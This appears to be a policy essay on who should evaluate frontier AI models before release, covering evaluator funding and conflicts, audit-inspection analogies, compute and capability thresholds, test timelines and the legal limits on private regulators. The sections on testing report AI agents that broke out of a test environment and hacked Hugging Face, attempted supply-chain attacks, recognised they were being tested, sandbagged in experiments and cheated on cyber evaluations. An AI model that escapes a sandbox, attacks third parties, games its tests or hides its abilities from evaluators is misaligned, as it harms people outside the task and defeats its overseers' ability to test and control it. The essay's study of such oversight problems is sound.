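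PCAOB inspectors reexamine a selection of audits at each firm. Their main measure is the share in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the following rates for the six largest firms:

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
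| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

According to the PCAOB, the rate for all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, higher than for the Big Four. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

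These rates overstate how often audits fail, because inspectors choose many audits for their high risk. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the client's accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, noted only one restatement of accounts linked to the 312 audits behind the 2025 figures in the table. The rates also don't show that auditors went easy on paying clients, since rushed or poorly trained staff make the same mistakes. They do show that more than twenty years after the reform, inspectors still found inadequate evidence in a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined, which the public would not have known without inspections.

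The figures have not fallen steadily since the reform, either. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then rose to 26% before falling to 8%. EY credits the latest improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and the extra improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the Trump administration, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The analysis suggests that the new board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation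 about a confidential process.

Enforcement also fell. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counted 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the chair left in July, and five afterward. The PCAOB has since proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. A low deficiency rate can mean better audits or weaker inspections, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They would have the same trouble interpreting a fall in failed tests reported by an AI body.

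### Who funds and staffs AI evaluators

According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of large donors. It does not charge developers for evaluations, but it has accepted computing credits and free use of their models. These do not increase anyone's salary, but testing a frontier model can be expensive, and a developer could make METR's work harder by withdrawing the credits.

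An evaluator that refuses developers' money may still depend on donors who have a conflict of interest. Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants, including one from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, though he has reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Nothing suggests that this affected Apollo's findings.

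Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI invited in November, is a venture-funded startup whose investors include Anthropic. It may therefore have to report on its investor's main rival. OpenAI can question Goodfire's motives if the report is harsh, and skeptics can suspect that it wants OpenAI as a customer if the report is lenient. A small stake may not affect Goodfire's researchers, but a body that decided on releases would need a rule against such holdings.

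Many of the people who run these organizations used to work for the companies they now examine. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, both came from OpenAI. Few other places teach people how frontier models work. Former employees also know where problems are likely to be and which questions a company would rather avoid. Some left because they thought their employer was careless, so their background could make them too harsh as easily as too lenient.

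### The dismissals at OpenAI

People also move from evaluators to developers. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, then at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, led a widely discussed paper on monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI, which announced on October 9, 2026, that it had fired them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang.

Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

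Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its AI agents' break-in to Hugging Face's servers, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

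The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can legitimately punish employees for leaking secrets, even to an evaluator it invited, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, and named it as an embedded assessor the following month.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. An evaluator with a generous budget and complete editorial control can still learn little if staff are afraid to talk to it.

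Written rules would help both sides. A developer could specify what its employees may tell an evaluator, and have someone outside management settle disputes before anyone loses a job. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to government authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not expressly cover conversations with a private evaluator. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who answer an accredited evaluator's questions in good faith.

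### What each remedy blocks

The usual remedies each deal with a different source of bias, so a body that adopted only one would remain exposed to the others.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | A developer cutting off the income of an evaluator it dislikes | Pressure from whoever controls the pool |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | A predictable choice when few are qualified |
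| Back-checks | Slanted or careless tests going unnoticed | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Rotation | Long relationships that make evaluators too trusting | The hope of winning other clients |
| Endowment | The need to please anyone for next year's money | The interests and opinions of donors and trustees |
| Cooling-off period | A quick job offer as a reward for leniency | Friendships, and shares bought earlier |
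| Independent majority | Industry members outvoting everyone else | Reliance on information from the companies |

A levy of just 0.1% on $100 billion in spending on computing power would raise $100 million a year, the amount Sexton wants for CAISI. An endowment that spent 4% a year would need $2.5 billion to provide the same income. With a smaller trust, the body eventually has to ask the company for more money, as Meta's Oversight Board showed. An endowment's advantage over a levy is that no legislature or agency can reduce it in a later budget.

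Rotation alone looks least promising. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because an audit firm with a reputation for leniency could find another plant to audit. In AI, rotation would also interrupt long investigations and soon run out of qualified replacements. Keeping the same organization but changing the people on its team every few years would lose less knowledge.

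Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from a developer to an auditor or back. This would stop an evaluator from approving a model in June and joining its developer in July. But a long wait would exclude many of the few hundred people with relevant experience. A more practical rule might bar new evaluators from testing their former employer's models for two years but let them test a rival's immediately, provided they had sold any shares in either company.

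An independent majority, such as the one on FINRA's board, matters mainly when a board votes. Most bias would enter earlier, when staff decide which tests to run and how to describe the results. The independent members would therefore need their own technical advisers and the right to order a second test.

The approach closest to the one that worked in Gujarat would be to pay evaluators from a pool, have someone other than the developer assign them, and regularly repeat their tests. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse a particular way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives and nobody knows which would suit frontier AI. That is a reasonable argument for caution about the details, but a weaker one for letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators in the meantime, since the evidence against that arrangement is better than the evidence for any of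 the replacements. None of these remedies guarantees access, so an evaluator that depended on a developer's permission would still have to worry about losing it.

### Neutrality toward governments

Removing the companies' influence over such a body can give the government more influence. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no accounting firm can threaten its budget. But the SEC approves that budget and appoints the board, and it used both powers after the administration changed.

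Thomas's SRO would have better protection, with a guaranteed minimum levy and governors whom only the board could remove. But its government supervisor would still have influence over it. The government could make threats or offer the security clearances, classified evidence and public contracts that evaluators want. An official could ask for a quick pass for a company that supplies the military or a slow review for one that has criticized the president.

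A body could make pressure from officials harder to hide by recording every contact with them about a pending case and publishing its decisions on a fixed schedule. The law should set that schedule so that officials can't easily interrupt it, as they did in June when they told CAISI to pause its public reports. The body also shouldn't depend on a single government for its finances. Avoiding this would be difficult for an American SRO with powers under American law, but easier for evaluators that also work for European or Asian customers.

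### Strong views about AI risk

Some evaluators hold beliefs about AI that payment rules would not change. Several leading evaluation organizations grew out of a community that considers an AI catastrophe a real possibility, and many of their donors belong to it too. David Sacks has accused Anthropic, which shares much of this outlook, of using fear to obtain regulations that suit it. People who agree with him would not trust METR or Apollo with a veto over releases, however carefully they avoided conflicts of interest.

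Worrying about evaluators' beliefs is reasonable, because those beliefs affect which dangers they look for and what they do when the evidence is unclear. An evaluator who expects disaster might fail a model over a weak sign of deception, but might also give the benefit of the doubt to a company whose leaders talk seriously about the danger. Someone who thinks the risks are fantasy, or that beating China matters most, would be just as biased. Excluding everybody with a firm opinion would leave few people who know the subject.

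Evaluators can still publish results that go against their expectations. In a 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Forecasters had expected the tools to save time, but the programmers took 19% longer with them. An organization that wanted only to raise the alarm about rapid AI progress would have had little reason to publicize that finding. This is only one example, and publishing a surprising result is easier than approving a model that one's colleagues consider dangerous.

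A body could limit the influence of beliefs by setting the standard for a pass before anyone tests the model. It could also ask its evaluators for predictions, such as the chance that outsiders will break a safeguard within three months, and compare them with what happened. Over time, this would show which evaluators overestimate or underestimate risk, at least for common failures. Catastrophes would be too rare to judge this way.

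For the most disputed decisions, the body could give the same model to two teams, one led by people worried about AI risk and the other by skeptics. If both found that a safeguard had failed, the developer could hardly blame the result on ideology. If they agreed on the facts but not on whether to release the model, the disagreement would be about how much risk to accept, as it probably was over the bird flu papers.

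## Whether outsiders can know enough in time

Two teams with opposite views on AI risk can check each other's work only if both can examine the model before the decision is due. They need access, skilled people and enough time, and somebody has to decide which models to examine. Even a careful test leaves some doubt about how a model would behave outside the test, and a body with a release veto has to approve or block the release despite that doubt.

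### Choosing which models to examine

Most proposals select models by training compute. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations in the main stage of training a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters active at once and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 80 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the 10²⁶ line in the FRONTIER Act and in Thomas's plan for an SRO. Ten percent more text would take it over the line. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an inspector could check it against records of chip use.

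However, developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers later training as well as the main stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about what the disclosure means for regulation. A rule that applied a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to each model separately would have missed most of Anthropic's releases in 2026.

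The line would probably still have covered Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, one model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. But an efficient company could stay below the line, as Thomas concedes. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 get about three times as much from each operation. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company using those methods could match it with 10²⁶. Another threefold improvement would put a model as capable as Fable 5 well below the line.

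Anthropic's own framework sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks objected on November 30 that this would burden smaller developers, because it is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison, because it means some leading models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The framework's revenue and spending thresholds would also exempt most small developers.

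In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different yardstick, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the training that teaches it to reason and follow instructions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Engineers often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

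Kaplan welcomed the idea but published figures that show its main weakness. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Training after pre-training made the difference, and a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more of it. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would accept such limits alongside other measures but warn that developers could game them. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

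Capability thresholds, such as Hassabis's benchmarks, avoid these problems because they measure the finished model, but the score depends on how hard the testers try. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an AI agent can use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how difficult a task it can solve. A legal threshold would have to specify the cap, and a hostile government could use more computing power than the cap allows. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

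The two kinds of threshold would work better together. A low threshold for compute or spending could determine which developers must run a standard set of automated tests, and the scores could determine which models get a full examination. Sacks's complaint about a 10²⁵ threshold would be much weaker if crossing it only meant a day of cheap tests.

### Access and skilled testers

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of a FINRA for AI with Kat Duffy. They point out that companies grant evaluators access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements, one release at a time. An evaluator who finds something worrying in one model therefore has no right to check whether the next has the same fault.

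Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use, which are no help before a release. When developers give assessors more access, they do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

What testers can learn depends on the access they have. Testers who can only query the finished product can check its safeguards but may never discover what the underlying model could do without them. For this reason, CAISI often gets versions with weaker safeguards. To investigate deception, testers may also need to see the model's private reasoning and internal workings, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

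Nguyen and colleagues expect qualified testers to be even scarcer than access. California is trying to develop a market for testers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for IVOs, and a second law that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The registry will help developers find qualified auditors but won't train new ones.

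Testers also need secure facilities. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or suppliers the target relies on). AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations and says more work remains. If a well-funded government institute can lose control of a test, a newly licensed IVO could too, so it would need secure facilities before examining any models.

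### How long a thorough test takes

A computer can run and mark thousands of benchmark questions in hours, but measuring how much a model would help a real attacker takes much longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one way to measure this for biological weapons, in which novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without. The testers measure how much access to the model raises the success rate.

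Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points, so the testers could not distinguish a model that hardly helped from one that tripled the success rate. Halving this uncertainty would take about 400 people in each group, and recruiting and supervising them could easily take longer than a month. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluators often don't report such uncertainty.

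Commercial schedules have allowed far less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days with its new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, although CAISI already had experience with OpenAI's models and could ask specific questions about cyberattacks.

Evaluators take longer when they are free to investigate in depth. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, Transluce planned six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo planned four months. These projects suggest that 30 days is enough only for questions that testers have prepared in advance and can answer with methods they have already used on earlier models. However, none of the projects was a review of one release, so they don't prove that such a review needs months.

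More time and access don't guarantee a clear answer, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The speed of AI research, which they were assessing, may be harder to measure than whether a model can break into a server, but a body deciding about loss of control would probably face similar doubts.

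### Models that recognize a test

Evaluators can no longer safely assume, as they traditionally have, that a model behaves during a test much as it would in use. In April 2026, AISI reported running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this may also be able to tell that its actions have no real consequences.

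According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research got an early version of the model in late January 2026, less than two weeks before its release in February. Apollo found no flagrant misbehavior, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken too long, so it gave no formal assessment. It was right not to treat an uninformative test as a pass. A release body in the same position would have had to extend the review or approve the release without an assessment.

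Developers can sometimes look inside the model to deal with this. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. Outsiders need deep access to try this, and they cannot be sure they have found every relevant pattern.

A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI tested ten methods of detecting it in a game between two teams. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training a sandbagging model on a correct example restored its full ability, but the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. Researchers had trained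 these models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be easier or harder to detect.

Scores can also overstate a model's skill. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. But the cheating may itself be a warning about how the model would treat rules in real use. To tell cheating from real skill, testers have to read records of what the model did, which takes longer than checking a score.

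### What a pass still proves

For several years, developers could justify many releases by showing that a model was too weak to be dangerous. If it failed at simple hacking tasks, it would presumably fail at hard ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, argues that this method is becoming harder to use because models now do so well that few tests can show the limits of their abilities. A model that scores 98% on a cyber test can do nearly everything on the test, but the score doesn't show how much more it can do. METR has also found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, according to the title of a report on its website.

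Developers of strong models must argue instead that their safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Both claims are harder to test than the claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Testers may find a jailbreak in the third week that nobody found in the first two, and good behavior in a test is weak evidence if the model recognized that it was being tested.

Testers also cannot rely on a pass given to an earlier version, because a newer model can be better at most tasks but behave worse in some situations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had.

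### An invented example with 1,000 models

Errors in such tests matter more when a failed test blocks a release. In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 models to a review body, and 50 of them are dangerous. The body's test catches 40 of the dangerous models (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones (10%). The body therefore blocks 135 models, 95 of them safe, and passes 865, 10 of them dangerous.

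A developer whose model failed could truthfully object that about 70% of failed models are safe. The body could reply, also truthfully, that a failed model is about 26 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed. The developer's objection would be stronger if dangerous models were rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would catch 4 of them and block about 100 safe ones.

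The body could give the 135 failed models a second, equally accurate test and block only those that failed again. If the two tests' errors were independent, the number of safe models blocked would fall from 95 to about 10. But 8 of the 40 dangerous models caught the first time would get through, bringing the number of dangerous models released to 18. If half of the 50 dangerous models recognized the original test and behaved well during it, that test would catch only 20 of them.

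The body can also change the cut-off, the score at which a model fails. The average harm from releasing a dangerous model is harder to guess than the cost of wrongly delaying a safe one, because most dangerous models might never cause a disaster. If each had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the average harm would be $1 billion. The table gives the total cost of errors under three cut-offs and three guesses about that harm, assuming each wrongful delay costs $100 million.

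| Cut-off | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models passed | Cost if average harm is $500 million | Cost if it is $1 billion | Cost if it is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19 | 20 | $11.9 billion | $21.9 billion | $101.9 billion |
| Middle | 95 | 10 | $14.5 billion | $19.5 billion | $59.5 billion |
| Strict | 285 | 2 | $29.5 billion | $30.5 billion | $38.5 billion |

The lenient cut-off is cheapest if the average harm is $500 million, the middle one if it is $1 billion, and the strict one if it is $5 billion. A better test would reduce the errors at every cut-off, but no test can determine how much a delay costs or how bad a disaster would be. Two bodies with the same evidence could therefore choose different cut-offs without either making a technical mistake.

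Real reviewers would know much less than this example assumes. Companies release so few frontier models each year, and disasters are so rare, that nobody can measure what share of models are dangerous or how many of the dangerous ones a test misses. Testers can estimate how often they overlook a fault by planting known faults in models and seeing how often colleagues find them, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

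### Thirty days against the pace of releases

A delay can hurt a developer more than it hurts the public. If a company loses $100 million in sales during a review because its customers buy from a rival, its owners lose that money, but the public loses only whatever advantage the delayed product had over the rival's. Developers will therefore tend to overstate how much a delay hurts everyone else. The public loses more when no rival offers the same ability, as when a hospital must wait for the first model that can find a flaw in its software.

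A 30-day review would delay each release by a month, but it wouldn't make releases less frequent, because a company can train its next model while testers examine the current one. A month is still a long delay for 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so a 30-day review would have taken almost half that time. The larger danger to the schedule is a queue of models waiting for review, which a short-staffed CAISI would also face under OpenAI's blueprint.

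Progress has also been speeding up, which makes each month matter more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had in the two years before. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. At that rate, users would miss three months' worth of ordinary progress during a 30-day review. The review would also be more useful, because the model would be further beyond anything the reviewers had tested before.

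Delaying a release weakens security if rivals don't wait. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If defenders had to wait 30 days for the best closed model, they would lose between a seventh and a quarter of the time before attackers could download something similar. This is a good reason to give trusted defenders access during the review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but a weaker reason to skip the review.

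### Release in stages

Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers that applies equally to individual releases. Acting too early may commit them to rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may expose the public to serious harm. Staged release eases the dilemma by producing evidence while relatively few people have the model. Outsiders would check the results before each expansion.

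The body would then need to answer a smaller question at each step. A two-week test could justify giving a model to 50 security firms, even if not to everyone. A fault found at that stage would also do less harm than one found after general release. In the invented example, if a month of limited use exposed 4 of the 10 dangerous models that passed, 6 would still reach the public. Careful customers don't behave like criminals, so limited use would probably reveal accidents and unreliable behavior better than deliberate misuse.

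Several recent proposals would have outsiders examine models continuously. California's November recommendations call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators embedded at Anthropic are also to report incidents and monitor how well the company oversees its AI agents. An evaluator who had followed a model for months would already know something about it when the developer asked to release it.

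On October 12, AISI published its latest guidance to developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it considers most urgent. The guidance addresses gaps that appear during training as well as evaluation, according to Daws (2026) in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. Nguyen and colleagues also reject certification at a single moment, because audit findings go out of date.

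Continued monitoring depends on somebody reporting what goes wrong, and a reporting threshold set too high can also hide problems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. Laws that require reports only after serious damage will leave out the near misses that would give an outside body the earliest warning. A lower threshold would produce more reports than officials could investigate, so they would need staff to sort them.

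None of this works after an open-weight model is released, and users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. AISI found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not survive further training. Testers would therefore have to try retraining an open-weight model before its release. If that took more than 30 days, the body would have a stronger case for extending the review than it would for a model the developer could switch off.

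## Whether a private body's refusal would bind

If testers found that an open-weight model became dangerous after retraining, its developer might disagree and publish the weights anyway. Whether an outside body could prevent this depends on how its decisions are enforced. A statute can bind every developer, but a contract binds only those that sign it. A body backed by neither has to rely on customers, insurers, cloud providers or other developers to make defying it too expensive.

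American law limits the use of statutes and contracts to make a private body's refusal binding. Congress cannot simply give a private body the government's power to ban a product, and rivals that agree to hold products back may break antitrust law.

### What Congress can hand to a private body

The private nondelegation doctrine draws heavily on two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

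In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a private nonprofit that helps run a fund for phone and internet service, mainly in rural and poor communities. The nonprofit estimates the fund's costs every quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what telecom companies must pay. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, can review its actions from scratch and decides the final figure.

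The challengers complained that the FCC approved the estimates almost automatically. The Court replied that this didn't matter as long as no recommendation could take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An AI agency could therefore accept nearly all of a private body's recommendations, which would help an agency with few experts of its own.

The Commerce Department's silence probably would not be enough to make a refusal binding, though. The FCC's figures are "deemed approved" after 14 days, but the Court pointed out that the commission has already reviewed them by then. A law that turned a private refusal into a ban unless the department objected within two weeks would be easier to attack. Unlike the nonprofit, which makes no policy, a release body would also have to decide how much danger is acceptable, unless Congress or an agency had already done so.

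### The challenges to FINRA and the horse-racing authority

FINRA has more power than the FCC's nonprofit, and the brokerage firm Alpine Securities has spent years fighting it. In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine sued, arguing among other things that a private company was using government power without enough government control.

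In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed, as Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. Expulsion closes a brokerage, and a later victory cannot bring the business back. Notice & Comment's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* notes that the majority avoided the larger question of whether FINRA has too much executive power. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact for now, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

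Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims in April 2026, largely because the SEC can review nearly everything FINRA does. Alpine plans to appeal. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from the record FINRA has compiled. An AI agency that read a private body's test report but couldn't repeat the tests would be open to the same criticism.

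Blocking a release partly resembles expulsion, because a developer that wins its appeal six months later cannot get back the time it would have had at the frontier. But the developer could keep selling its older models during the appeal, so a court might treat a refusal as a milder penalty than expulsion.

The horse-racing case is more threatening to a private AI regulator. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not reject a rule it considered bad policy. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the rules, the same kind of power the SEC has over FINRA. All three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking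 system have accepted it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

They disagree about enforcement. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Authority could not constitutionally investigate people, demand their records, search their premises, fine them and sue them without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a fine afterward, but Judge Duncan (2026) reasoned in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that enforcement has already happened by then. The penalty usually applies during the appeal, and if the accused person settles, the FTC may never decide the case. Duncan compared the system to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines.

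The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three nearby states, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. In its view, the FTC can use its rulemaking power to control how the Authority enforces the law. Oklahoma and other states have asked the Supreme Court to overturn that decision. Their request was still pending on August 28, when *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gave the government's response. The Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold. More challenges are coming, including a case against the SEC in which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm, argued that "the Constitution forbids privatizing the presidency".

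Thomas anticipates part of this problem in his design for an AI SRO. He would let a government supervisor enforce the rules directly against developers, because he thinks giving the SRO sole enforcement power would raise nondelegation problems. But he expects most disputes to end in a settlement with the SRO's staff, and Duncan treated settlements as evidence that the private body was the real enforcer.

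Thomas's rule that only the board could remove the SRO's governors creates another difficulty. One reason Duncan gave for why the SEC has more control over FINRA than the FTC has over horse racing was that the SEC can remove FINRA's board members for cause. The supervisor in Thomas's plan would have other strong powers, which might be enough. But by making the governors more independent of politicians, the rule also makes it easier to argue that nobody in government controls them.

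The table shows a cautious division of work under these rulings. The Sixth Circuit would probably allow the private body more freedom in the last three rows.

| Task | Private body | Supervising agency |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Drafts them | Approves, rejects or changes them |
| Testing a model the developer has submitted | Does the work and reports the result | Can repeat the test |
| Demanding records or searching premises | Asks the agency to act | Approves each demand or makes it itself |
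| Refusing a release | Recommends refusal, with reasons | Decides before the refusal takes effect |
| Fining or suing a developer | Proposes the penalty | Approves the fine and brings the lawsuit |

A developer could release its model while the agency was still considering the recommendation, which would make a later refusal useless for open weights. Congress could prevent this by passing a statute that barred the release of any covered model until the agency had acted on the private body's report. The agency might have seven days to act. The private body would then never stop a model on its own authority. The final decision would belong to officials whom the president can fire after *Trump v. Slaughter*, although they would have to explain their reasons publicly if they overruled the experts.

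### Giving up the decision by contract

A developer could agree by contract to obey a private body, much as companies agree to accept an arbitrator's award. The contract would transfer no government power, so the nondelegation doctrine wouldn't apply.

A developer's promise to obey the body's refusal is hard to enforce. Courts usually compensate the injured party for its losses, and the body would have lost very little if the developer ignored it. A judge could order the developer to keep its promise if money would not repair the harm, but the body would have to go to court before the model was released.

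The contract could instead require the developer to post a deposit that it would lose if it released a model after a refusal. If a month's delay would cost the developer $300 million and it saw a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed $600 million to deter a release. American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant only as punishment, so the parties would need to justify the amount as a reasonable estimate of the harm.

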